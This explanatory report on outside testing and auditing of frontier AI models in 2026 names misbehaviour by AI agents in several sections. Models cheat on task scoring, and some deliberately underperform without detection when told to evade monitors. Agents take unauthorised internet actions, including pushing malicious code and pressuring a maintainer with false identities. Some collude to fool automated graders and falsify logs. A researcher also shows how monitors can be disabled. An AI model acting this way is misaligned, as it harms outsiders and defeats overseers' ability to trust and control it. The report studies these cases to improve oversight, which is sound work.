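In June 2026, METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol to estimate the length of task it could complete half the time. METR makes this estimate by fitting a curve to a model's success rates on tasks of different lengths. The estimates ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored the model's cheating, and METR did not consider them robust.

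How an evaluator scores cheating can greatly change the estimate of the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. Suppose a model attempts 20 tasks that would each take a person 16 hours. It completes eight legitimately, cheats on eight and fails four. If cheating counts as failure, the success rate is 40% and the estimate is probably less than 16 hours. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 80% and the estimate is well above 16 hours. If the evaluator has few tasks longer than 16 hours, most of that higher estimate comes from extending the fitted curve beyond the data, and a small change in the curve's slope can add many hours.

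Counting cheating as failure may understate what a model can do, since it might have completed some tasks properly without the shortcut, but counting it as success credits the model with a skill the task was not meant to measure. An evaluator could also close the shortcut and rerun the tasks, though this takes time and the model may find another shortcut.

This is a serious problem for any law that sets a numerical threshold. If a law applied to models that could complete 40-hour tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol would have been well below the threshold under one scoring rule and far above it under another. Pre-registration would have to cover the scoring rule too.

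### What happens when a model recognises a test?

Cheating mostly makes a model look more capable, but a model that recognises a test may also make itself look safer. In an open statement reported by NPR, the OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam wrote that models are becoming so aware of their situation that "we are losing the ability to evaluate them" when they believe no one is watching or controlling them.

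Several trials support his concern. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes earlier joint work with OpenAI showing that models' awareness of tests and oversight affects how they behave. AISI considered such awareness the main limitation of its September results on GPT-6 Astra, because the model may have behaved differently after noticing signs of a simulation.

Hiding those signs is hard. In an experiment that AISI published in April, its staff ran an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox, an isolated environment for running software, and tried to hide from the agent where it was. The agent still identified AISI by name, inferred the identity of one of its operators and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research.

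Evaluators can look for signs of awareness in a model's written reasoning, but this may become less reliable. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information. When OpenAI instructed the model to evade its monitors, it could deliberately underperform in tests without being detected, but these experiments do not show that it does so without instruction. In a September 9 update to the system card, OpenAI cautioned that not observing failures does not prove that a model is reliable in other settings.

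But a model may also attack a real system more freely if it wrongly believes the system is part of a simulation. AISI's figure of 29.2% could therefore be too low or too high as an estimate of what GPT-6 Astra would do outside a test. Based on its transcripts and earlier incidents, AISI judged only that similar behaviour was possible outside a simulation.

Tests of ability are less affected than tests of conduct when a model knows it is being tested. A model that breaks into Zero Energy has the skill to do so, whether or not it believes the situation is real. If it fails, or behaves well throughout, the evaluator has to consider whether it would do the same in ordinary use. Alex Mallen of the non-profit Redwood Research still thinks the findings can be meaningful. He told NPR there was fairly strong evidence that current models do not game tasks to pursue very long-term goals beyond the task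 itself.

### Tests that harmed outsiders

In 2026 several tests of dangerous abilities affected people and companies that had nothing to do with them.

On July 28, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems. Agents in a cyber evaluation were taking actions on the open internet that AISI had not authorised. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 such actions in 10 of 122 runs. Seventeen involved Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two involved GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused. AISI found no evidence of harm but wrote that several cases had come close to causing it.

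Both GPT-5.6 Sol actions came from a single run, so one of the model's 35 runs (3%) involved unauthorised actions, compared with nine of the 43 runs that used Mythos 5 (21%). These percentages are a poor guide to how often either model would misbehave because the runs were not independent. Some agents found and used accounts and instructions that another agent had left online.

AISI traced the incident partly to its own decisions. It had allowed internet access so that agents could download tools, and in some runs a faulty prompt made it seem that agents could complete the task only by going beyond its scope. OpenAI says the prompt named several systems as out of scope but did not explain how the agents could use the internet. The faulty prompt was only part of the cause, because some agents went beyond the scope even when they had the instructions they needed to complete the task properly.

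AISI stopped the related evaluations and cut off its staff's access to the most capable models within about an hour of the alert. It has since required a specific reason for allowing internet access, begun adding monitoring that can block actions during a test, and introduced checks that tasks can be solved as intended. It also planned an outside review by METR. By August 4, when Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported the incident, a second testing organisation had disclosed similar cases.

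Anthropic found four incidents in evaluations that one outside partner had built. Claude was told it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. Anthropic signed an agreement that gives METR wide-ranging access to investigate, including access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents.

OpenAI changed its own testing after its agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. It tightened the isolation of its models, encrypted stored versions of GPT-6 Astra and set up monitoring that alerts people who can stop a task. Staff also had to test the model's behaviour before the company could use it internally. OpenAI paused work that did not meet the new requirements until it did.

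Outside testing can therefore create some of the danger it is supposed to detect. A law that required more tests but not safe conditions for them could lead to more accidents. Restricting a model makes a test somewhat less realistic, but the test can still be useful. AISI ran all of the Zero Energy tests with internet access turned off and still obtained one of the year's clearest results.

### Six days inside OpenAI

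The Hugging Face break-in also tested how outsiders might investigate an AI accident. OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. Goyal and colleagues describe this as the only external investigation. They add that the incident did not trigger mandatory reporting under California's SB 53, which narrowly defines the incidents that developers must report.

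*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) concluded that about 1,200 agents had found a way to communicate although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 700 joined the attack. The agents' main purpose seems to have been to learn how the evaluation's automated scoring worked so that they could fool it. Many had mistakenly been given tasks that they could not complete in the permitted way. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol.

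The investigation covered seven questions that the two sides had agreed to on July 29. Six closely resembled questions METR had already proposed for such inquiries, including which models were involved and whether the agents had concealed their actions. OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether the nature of the evaluation had contributed to what happened.

The agreement did not cover how training had produced the behaviour, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned fixes would work. According to The Decoder, METR had previously said that a full investigation should look for causes in training and assess the planned fixes, and could take weeks or months. The public therefore learned a good deal about what the agents had done, but much less about why or whether it could happen again.

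OpenAI initially planned for the researchers to spend two days on its premises. It later invited them back twice, for a total of six days, to fill gaps in their data. At first they had about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had assembled by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the final visit they received 1,196 transcripts, some of them already in the first set, from a broader search for agents that had used the main communication channel.

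To check how complete their evidence was, the researchers then took 100 messages at random and looked for the agents that had written them. They estimated that their transcripts covered the agents responsible for well over 95% of the relevant messages. This check is useful for any auditor who depends on the company for records. The extra visits also led the researchers to expand and revise the report substantially, so stopping after two days would have produced a noticeably worse account.

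The outsiders could not send questions or tasks to the main model, so they could not rerun events to test their explanations. OpenAI said its own researchers could not use the model either. The outsiders spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth, but they had to ask for data instead of searching the company's systems themselves.

Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, far more than three people could read in six days, so the investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them. OpenAI provided free credits worth roughly $400,000 for this work. The model had taken part in the incident, and the investigators could not rule out that it misled them. They caught several errors and expected that others remained. More than 7% of the transcripts also contained records that agents had deliberately falsified, apparently in small experiments, so an auditor in a similar case could not assume that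 a complete log is accurate.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the report except the scope and terms of the engagement. The investigators could say whether they thought a redaction mattered, and they stated that, apart from what they noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. They took no payment for the assessment. OpenAI published a separate report, which the investigators had not seen in advance and did not check.

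Wijk and colleagues consider the exercise an excellent precedent, and the unflattering findings suggest that OpenAI did not use its redactions simply to protect its reputation. Still, six days is less than the "weeks to a few months" that Brundage and colleagues expect for their lowest level of assurance. The investigators saw raw reasoning that an auditor at that level might never see, but this did not make up for their lack of authority to follow the evidence into OpenAI's training methods or its repairs.

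### What became of the September pledges?

Outside evaluators usually test a nearly finished model before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo wanted to become an embedded evaluator, so it stood to benefit from this conclusion, but the argument fits what happened at OpenAI.

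METR and Redwood had already tried a form of embedded evaluation at OpenAI. Each sent one researcher between July 21 and August 11 to examine the company's system for monitoring its agents. The researchers could see internal code and documents and speak to some technical staff, but OpenAI had someone accompany them and required them to use company devices that stayed on the premises.

The researchers found several vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitoring system. OpenAI said it had fixed all the flaws that affected its production safeguards, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary on October 22. METR and Redwood had agreed not to disclose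 on their own what OpenAI had redacted.

That pilot is good evidence that outside testers can find flaws that a developer then fixes. Jefferson Public Radio's *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* reports that California legislator Rebecca Bauer-Kahan worries companies may use testing as a performance to reassure people. The flaws METR and Redwood found suggest that this pilot was more than a performance, but it gave the public little way to check the flaws or the fixes.

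On September 12, Amodei pledged that Anthropic would give independent embedded evaluators access comparable to an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that OpenAI would do the same. The two companies have since taken different approaches.

Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator within days. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the work, and Anthropic pays for it. By early October Anthropic was also discussing pilots with non-profits that would use their own funding, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic acknowledged that standards for evaluators' access, reporting and funding were still unsettled. Until they are settled, the promise of employee-like access is little evidence that Accenture could publish a finding Anthropic disliked. METR's investigation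 of the four Anthropic incidents is separate and has a narrower purpose.

OpenAI took longer but chose several evaluators. On November 16 it signed agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire for a first phase that mostly concerned models during training and internal use. OpenAI said each evaluator would get access based on what its evaluation needed, which could include source code, training data, monitoring systems and versions of a model saved during training.

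In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi welcomed the choice of evaluators but argued that access limited to each evaluation's needs falls short of Altman's promise. He also noted that OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling its commitments under the White House accord and did not mention the September pledge. He is right about the wording, since an evaluator who can see only what OpenAI considers relevant may miss a problem nobody thought to look for. How much this matters depends on whether OpenAI expands access when an evaluator asks.

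Apollo's agreement has the most detailed public description. Six of its staff will spend four months inside OpenAI investigating whether models try to undermine their own safety controls or those of later models. They will examine whether training encourages this behaviour, whether tests can bring it out, whether it has occurred during internal use, and whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo plans to publish two reports.

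The terms are more open than those METR and Redwood accepted in the summer. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how any redaction affects its conclusions. To publish information from conversations with employees, Apollo must either establish it independently or get OpenAI to confirm it in a formal statement. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so.

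Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), published before the agreement, warned that embedded evaluation may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on the company's decisions. Six people for four months is a considerable improvement on three people for six days. It is not yet known whether their findings will influence decisions, because the work had barely begun by December and should continue until about March 2027.

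## Can auditors be independent of the companies they assess?

In most of the 2026 trials, the developer chose its assessors, decided what they could see and could remove parts of their reports. Readers of a favourable report therefore need to know how free the assessors were to criticise the developer.

### How dependence arises

An evaluator can go easy on a developer without taking a bribe or meaning to mislead anyone, because a developer that dislikes a report can hire someone else next time. Evaluators have told California legislator Rebecca Bauer-Kahan that they have to be careful "because we want them to let us back in", according to Jefferson Public Radio.

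Refusing the developer's money removes only part of this pressure. METR doesn't charge developers for evaluations, but it needs access to their unreleased models and uses their products without paying for all the computing power. METR acknowledged in a disclosure quoted by NPR that this gives it an incentive to keep "a cordial relationship with AI companies".

Apollo Research, by contrast, generally asks developers to pay a fair market price, according to its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025). It refuses fees that depend on the result and bars staff with a financial interest in a developer from evaluations of that developer. These rules prevent a developer from buying a particular conclusion, but Apollo still has a reason to want the next contract.

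An auditor's other business with the developer can matter more to its independence than the evaluation fee. Anthropic pays Accenture for its embedded evaluation, and the two companies have also run a joint business group under a partnership they announced in December 2025, according to Tom's Guide. This other work promotes business use of Anthropic's tools, according to NPR, so a damaging finding could hurt sales that Accenture is helping to make. NPR also reports that the companies' press releases about the evaluation didn't mention the potential conflict.

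Individual staff at auditing organisations also have ties to AI companies. METR has disclosed that it works from a research centre that also hosts some employees of AI companies, and that some people on one of its evaluations had close personal relationships with such employees. Some evaluators may still own shares in a developer they used to work for, and others may hope to work for one. Kahn (2026), in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute*, notes that the companies often make lucrative job offers to the few people qualified to audit them.

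Finally, the developer may control the text of an auditor's report. METR (2026) noted at the top of its June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve it. OpenAI approved the report even though it described the model's cheating, but readers can't tell whether METR left anything out because it expected an objection.

METR had obtained better terms for a wider study a month earlier. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, and none had the right to approve the public report. However, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) discloses that any company could have withdrawn silently before approving the use of its confidential information, so readers can't rule out that a fifth company took part and then left.

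METR also admitted that its need for good working relationships had influenced its decisions. It rarely contested redactions, avoided inviting comparisons between companies, and left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its main assessment. It still stood by its conclusions. Few evaluators disclose this much, so METR's reports may look more compromised than others only because METR is more open.

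### Would competition make auditors lenient?

Fathom is a non-profit that campaigns for independent verification organizations. Its *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes a scheme in which government sets safety standards in terms of outcomes, and licensed expert bodies compete to verify whether AI systems meet them. Developers join voluntarily, in return for a trusted certificate and more legal certainty. Fathom argues that most regulators lack the speed and technical capacity to do this work themselves, and that companies lack sufficient incentive to put the public's interests first. Competition is supposed to encourage better ways of measuring safety.

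The policy researcher Keller Scholl argues in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* that competition between licensed auditing bodies will discourage thorough testing. Developers will prefer the faster and cheaper body, so one that runs extra tests, and therefore takes longer and charges more, will lose clients. Scholl expects each body to do only the minimum that the government requires.

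Scholl's main example is the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks bundled loans and paid an agency to rate the bundle. If an analyst thought a bundle didn't deserve the top rating, the bank could go to a more compliant agency. The agencies had government certification, much as verification bodies would. But the penalties for bad ratings came years later and were never large enough to threaten an agency's survival, while a strict agency would have lost business immediately.

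One study of ratings supports part of this account. It compared two agencies' ratings of the same companies, with one agency paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies plausibly had more business at stake.

Arthur Andersen, which audited the energy company Enron, had a different conflict of interest. Koivula and Tlaie recount that it earned millions in consulting fees from Enron and ignored signs of fraud. Andersen's clients abandoned it after Enron collapsed, so a bad reputation can destroy an auditor. But by then, employees and pensioners had already lost their money. Scholl adds that governments have since deliberately avoided destroying large accounting firms because so few remain.

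Fines may be too small to replace the threat of closure as a deterrent. The accountants of FTX, the failed cryptocurrency exchange, paid a $745,000 fine. An AI auditor might earn $1 million a year from a developer and expect a strict report to end the contract. If a lenient report carried a 10% chance of a fine that size, the expected fine would be $74,500, far less than a year's lost fees.

Scholl's argument is most convincing for harms that don't affect the buyer. A hospital has a reason to want strict tests of how a model handles second-language text, because errors would harm its patients. It has much less reason to pay extra for a model that has passed strict tests of whether it helps attackers. Customers may therefore reward careful auditing of reliability but not of catastrophic risk, the main reason for auditing frontier developers.

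Freedman's scheme could still work if the government's standard were demanding and the government could detect poor verification. Competition over speed would then do less harm, since a body that verified poorly could lose its licence. Scholl points out that under Fathom's version, a verification body can penalise a developer only by withdrawing certification, which would end the body's own income from that client. An earlier proposal by the academic Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic's Jack Clark would have let private regulators impose other meaningful penalties.

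### An experiment with pollution auditors

There is experimental evidence that changing who chooses and pays auditors can make them more honest, though it comes from factories rather than AI companies. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment run with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. Plants there with high pollution potential had needed a yearly audit since 1996. The auditors in the experiment were private firms that visited a plant three times a year, measured its pollution and reported the readings to the regulator.

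The existing system had many of the safeguards that people now propose for AI. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and limited each team to 15 plants a year. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and auditors could lose their certification for inaccurate reports. But each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Auditors and plants said that a report could cost as little as $200 to $300, which was less than the estimated cost of taking and analysing the readings at most plants, so some auditors were presumably not taking all of them.

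Duflo and colleagues ran the experiment on all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions, and randomly assigned half the plants in each region to new rules.

| | Existing system | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | By the plant | By random assignment |
| Payment | By the plant, at a negotiated price | From a central pool, at a flat rate that covered the work and a modest profit |
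| Checks on readings | Very few | A 20% chance that a technical agency would repeat the readings unannounced |
| Reward for accuracy | None | Pay linked to accuracy in the second year |

The researchers sent the same technical agencies to a random sample of plants audited under the existing system to check how honest those audits were. They found that 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit, and many of the false readings were just below it.

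Under the new rules, auditors were 23 percentage points less likely to report a false pass, which implies a false-pass rate of about 6%. A separate survey about six months after the last audit visit found that average pollution at plants under these rules was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the other plants (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). The dirtiest plants improved most. They also had the most to fear from honest reports, because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit.

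Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new rules, so the improvement didn't come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

Duflo and colleagues introduced all the changes together, so they couldn't tell from the experiment how much each one contributed. They had weaker, non-experimental evidence that linking pay to accuracy had an effect of its own. They also caution that the results may not apply to other industries or countries.

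### How much of this applies to AI?

The Gujarat results are a good reason to doubt that licensing and rotation alone can keep AI auditors honest, since Gujarat had both and false reports were still common. The results are weaker evidence against enforced licensing, because Gujarat's regulator considered the audits so unreliable that it barely reviewed them. A regulator that checked the audits and withdrew certificates might have got better results.

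Repeating a measurement is harder for AI models than for chimney emissions, because two competent evaluators who use different settings can get very different scores from the same model. Technicians who sample the same chimney within a few weeks of each other should get similar readings, and the law sets a limit for those readings. A second evaluator could rerun a sample of tests on a stored copy of the model with the original settings, but that would mostly catch false or careless reporting. It wouldn't reveal that the first evaluator had agreed to leave out a question that was awkward for the company.

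Planted flaws might work better. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal in which an inspector's employer secretly changes something and checks whether the inspector reports it. A government could similarly give evaluators a version of a model with a hidden weakness that the government already knows about. An evaluator who didn't report it might be incompetent or dishonest, and the government would want to know about either.

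Random assignment also works less well with a handful of developers than with 473 plants. An evaluator would soon get the same developer again, and a team that specialises in biology can't simply take over a test of network attacks.

Perhaps the most important difference is that the regulator in Gujarat had the power to act on audits. A plant that failed to submit one could lose its water and electricity, and the regulator often penalised plants when it had evidence of violations. Duflo and colleagues presume that plants cut pollution because they expected the regulator to receive more reliable reports. If nobody has the power to act on an AI audit, more honest audits will inform the public but may not make developers change much.

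### A small field with powerful clients

Freedman estimated in September 2026 that the evaluation field had a few dozen organisations worldwide. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) describes METR, Apollo Research and Transluce as small groups in a mostly non-profit field. The computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian told CNBC that "to a degree, the problem, as always, is money."

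METR gets most of its funding from donations by foundations and individuals, and a small part from a contract with the EU's AI Office. METR states on its website that it has not accepted funding from AI companies and cannot take donations made by, or at the direction of, employees of frontier developers. Elizabeth Barnes of METR points out that this policy is expensive because METR has to compete with the developers for researchers.

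AVERI, the institute that Miles Brundage founded to promote frontier AI auditing, has accepted donations from current and former non-executive employees of frontier developers. By January 2026, it had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it wanted for two years of work. AVERI develops policy and standards and doesn't plan to conduct audits, so the employees' donations create a less direct conflict of interest than they would at METR.

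Donations have drawbacks too. Koivula and Tlaie call philanthropic support unpredictable and too small to fund a large auditing system. Donors may also prefer certain results. Someone who gives because they fear a catastrophe might be more impressed by alarming findings than reassuring ones.

Evaluators have the most freedom when they don't need the developer's permission to use a model. The start-up Gray Swan says it funds its own public assessments and keeps editorial control over the conclusions, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*. Among the models it tested, Gray Swan rated an Nvidia model the most vulnerable to attacks that hide instructions in other content, even though it had developed 12 new safety tests with Nvidia. So a commercial relationship doesn't always suppress bad results. But testing without permission is limited to models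 that outsiders can already use.

### Why did OpenAI dismiss three researchers?

Outside evaluators also depend on a company's employees to explain its records and tell them which ones to request. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Balesni and Korbak linked their dismissals to their contacts with evaluators.

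Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR and Redwood's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. In a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI told him it was dismissing him over how he communicated with METR but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. He believed the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

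Balesni said OpenAI told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as an accusation of leaking its intellectual property. He denied leaking any. Wang wrote that OpenAI dismissed her for accessing an executive's email. She said she had once needed the inbox for her work and couldn't get the IT department to remove her access afterwards.

OpenAI denied punishing anyone for raising concerns. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), which carries NPR's report, OpenAI said all three fired employees had broken its rules on sensitive information more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. METR declined to comment on the dismissals.

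These accounts don't establish who is right. A company can have good reasons to dismiss someone for mishandling secrets, and employees may be unable to defend themselves publicly without disclosing more secrets. But even if OpenAI's account is accurate, the dismissals could discourage other employees from talking to evaluators, because if they don't know exactly which rule someone broke, they can't be sure how to avoid breaking it. Balesni said former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones.

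Balesni and Korbak also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to stop working with METR. That hasn't happened, and METR was one of the four evaluators that signed agreements with OpenAI in November. According to Zvi, all three researchers still criticised the terms as a retreat from employee-level access. Balesni recalled that in his last week, evaluators were still negotiating for small improvements in access that he thought OpenAI's chief executive had already promised.

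### Who decides what evaluators can publish?

Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei proposed embedded evaluators in September and said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI said assessors should have "editorial independence". But two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that as recently as October 5, both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that Anthropic's position in talks with some evaluators appeared to have changed by October 8.

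Anthropic said this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions. It told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, conclusions and publications, but it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new firms while the two sides got to know each other. If Anthropic's first embedded evaluator, Accenture, counts as a new firm, Anthropic could block its reports. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking to approve whole reports. It would redact confidential information, and evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

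Companies have reason to worry that an evaluator who learns how they train their models could take that knowledge to a rival. But evaluators may need the same information to judge how dangerous a model is. If an evaluator finds that a training method teaches models to deceive their monitors, redacting the method may also remove the evidence.

One proposal in the negotiations would stop evaluators from working inside more than one developer at a time. This would protect secrets but make each evaluator more dependent on a single company and less able to notice that two developers have the same weakness.

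Developers can also influence a report without deleting anything. METR and Redwood edited the structure, emphasis and tone of their Hugging Face report after receiving OpenAI's comments. They also said that the risk of discouraging developers from inviting outsiders to investigate serious incidents had affected how they wrote, edited and redacted it. A right to publish wouldn't remove this pressure, because the evaluators were concerned about access to future investigations.

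### Which remedies remove which dependence?

Most proposals deal with one or two of these ties and leave the others in place.

| Remedy | What it reduces | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled levy | Reliance on one developer's fees | The developer may still limit access |
| Assignment by a public body | The developer's power to choose a lenient assessor | Assessors may have less reason to improve their methods |
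| Licence revocation | The gain from writing lenient reports | Nobody may detect the leniency |
| Limits on job moves and shareholdings | The hope of a job or a profit | Too few qualified people may remain |
| Publication rights | The developer's control of the text | Evaluators may censor themselves to keep access |
| Liability | The gain from ignoring danger | Courts may act only after the harm |

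Koivula and Tlaie have the most detailed plan for a levy. Each leading developer would contribute, for example, 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI to a common fund, so a company that spent $20 billion would pay $10 million. Brundage and colleagues estimate that an audit providing moderate assurance would cost $1 million or more, so that contribution would cover several. An independent non-profit would run the fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. Anthropic has endorsed the idea of pooled funding. The developers' Frontier Model Forum would help start the fund, so developers could still gain influence through the fund's rules on who qualifies as an assessor.

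Assignment by a public body is closest to what Duflo and colleagues tried. Scholl objects that random assignment would destroy the competition meant to improve verification. Gujarat had little competition of that kind to lose, because auditors were competing to supply cheap reports and the method of measuring pollution was already well established. The objection is stronger for AI, because evaluators are still inventing their methods. A government could reduce the problem by funding research separately, or by giving more work to evaluators who find more of the planted flaws.

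A regulator may hesitate to revoke a licence when there are so few evaluators, much as governments have hesitated to close large accounting firms. Strict limits on job moves would leave even fewer. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have had some contact with the companies. Requiring people to sell their shares and stay out of assessments of former employers might be more practical than banning them from the profession.

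An auditor who could be sued for a negligent report would have more reason to be careful, but the risk might lead a small non-profit to refuse the work. Koivula and Tlaie would instead use liability for harm caused by AI to give developers a reason to invest in rigorous assessments. A developer that expected to pay for an accident would have more reason to want an auditor who found the danger before an accident happened.

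None of these measures gives an evaluator much power over a developer that can refuse. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power", and that changing this would require a law making outside evaluations compulsory and specifying how extensive they should be. *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (Johnson, 2026) reports that an expert panel in California recommended mandatory independent audits in November. But Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, warns that organisations tend to do the minimum when they undergo an assessment only to satisfy the law, and that assessors may find it harder to persuade them to make deeper changes.

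### Is closer access worth the loss of distance?

Embedded evaluators can find problems that more distant evaluators would miss. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes how a METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that monitors the company's AI agents. Posing as a misbehaving agent, the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the attempt almost immediately if they had also been reading the researcher's notes. METR concluded that current models would find it very hard to repeat the attack, because they need to write out their reasoning. An evaluator who could only send requests to a released model could not have discovered the weakness or learned why it was less serious than it looked.

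A member of Anthropic's staff had initiated that collaboration, so good relations with employees can help an evaluator find faults, though they can also tempt it to overlook them. Duflo and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that auditors who are deeply involved in a client's interests find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial. Their own results suggest that better incentives can still make auditors more honest. However, a pollution auditor who spent three days a year at a plant had much less time to make friends there than someone who works beside a developer's staff for four months.

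Zvi points out that under OpenAI's November agreements, the four evaluators can't use the company's internal messaging system and can speak only to certain staff. None of the four has been asked to check whether OpenAI follows its safety commitments. Transluce cannot tell the public what it learns about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Goodfire's assessments are mainly for OpenAI's researchers. OpenAI had also reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire is said to have turned down the offer.

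An embedded evaluator with these restrictions can still help a developer fix its systems, which doesn't require much independence because the developer wants to know about the faults. Reassuring the public requires more independence, which could come from a separate team that has no continuing relationship with the developer and checks a sample of the embedded team's evidence, including what that team left out. In their September letter, more than 200 researchers and evaluators suggested a similar arrangement, in which developers would give several groups the same access as their own safety staff. If one group softened its findings to keep its place, another might publish what the first left out.

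## How have legislators written testing and audits into law?

As of December 2026, no American law requires a developer to pass an independent test before releasing a frontier model. Legislators have mostly required developers to disclose how they test their models, and have begun to regulate the people who check them. Illinois has gone furthest by requiring annual audits, starting in 2028. Stricter requirements are still only bills, recommendations or company proposals.

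| Design | Status | Who it covers | Who assesses | What they check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Law, with a voluntary code on how to comply | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | The developer and, under the code, outside evaluators | Whether systemic risks are acceptable under criteria the developer sets |
| California SB 53 | Law | Developers of models above 10²⁶ training operations, with most duties for those with revenue over $500 million | The developer, with outsiders optional | Risks named in the law, using the developer's own framework |
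| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Law, not yet fully in operation | Auditors | Registered auditors and designated IVOs | Controls needed to comply with state law |
| Illinois SB 315 | Law, with audits from 2028 | Developers in the same stricter tier as SB 53 | An independent auditor hired by the developer | Whether the developer follows its own framework |
| White House accord | Pledge | The six companies that signed | Outside assessors | The companies' internal controls |
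| FRONTIER Act | Bill | Developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in development spending over three years | Independent assessors | Governance, risk monitoring and safeguards |
| Anthropic's June framework | Company proposal | Developers of models above 10²⁵ operations that also meet a revenue or spending threshold | At least one independent evaluator | Four kinds of catastrophic risk |
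| California's November report | Recommendation | Major developers of advanced models | Licensed IVOs | Baseline standards set by the state |

### Outside tests under the EU code

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to evaluate models with systemic risk but doesn't specify who must do it. Companies that sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, promise to have both their own staff and qualified independent evaluators test these models. A company that doesn't sign must still comply with the Act and show how it does so.

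Under the code, a developer can skip the outside evaluation if its new model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already gone through the full risk assessment. Broadly, the new model must do no better than the earlier one on quick tests of dangerous abilities, and the developer must foresee no new route to serious harm. A developer can also skip the evaluation if it looks early for a qualified evaluator, for instance through a public call lasting 20 business days, and finds nobody. In that case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the model's risks are acceptable.

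Exempting similar models makes sense for minor updates, since there are too few evaluators to examine every one. But the developer itself decides whether a model is similar enough, and an update can change a model in ways that quick tests miss. The exception for unsuccessful searches is more worrying. Evaluators might turn down the work because the developer offers only four days of access or wants to approve their report, and the developer could then say it had found no one. How often this happens will depend on how closely the Commission's AI Office examines developers' explanations.

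### Disclosure in California

California began by requiring disclosure. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with certain weapons, committing a serious crime such as a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

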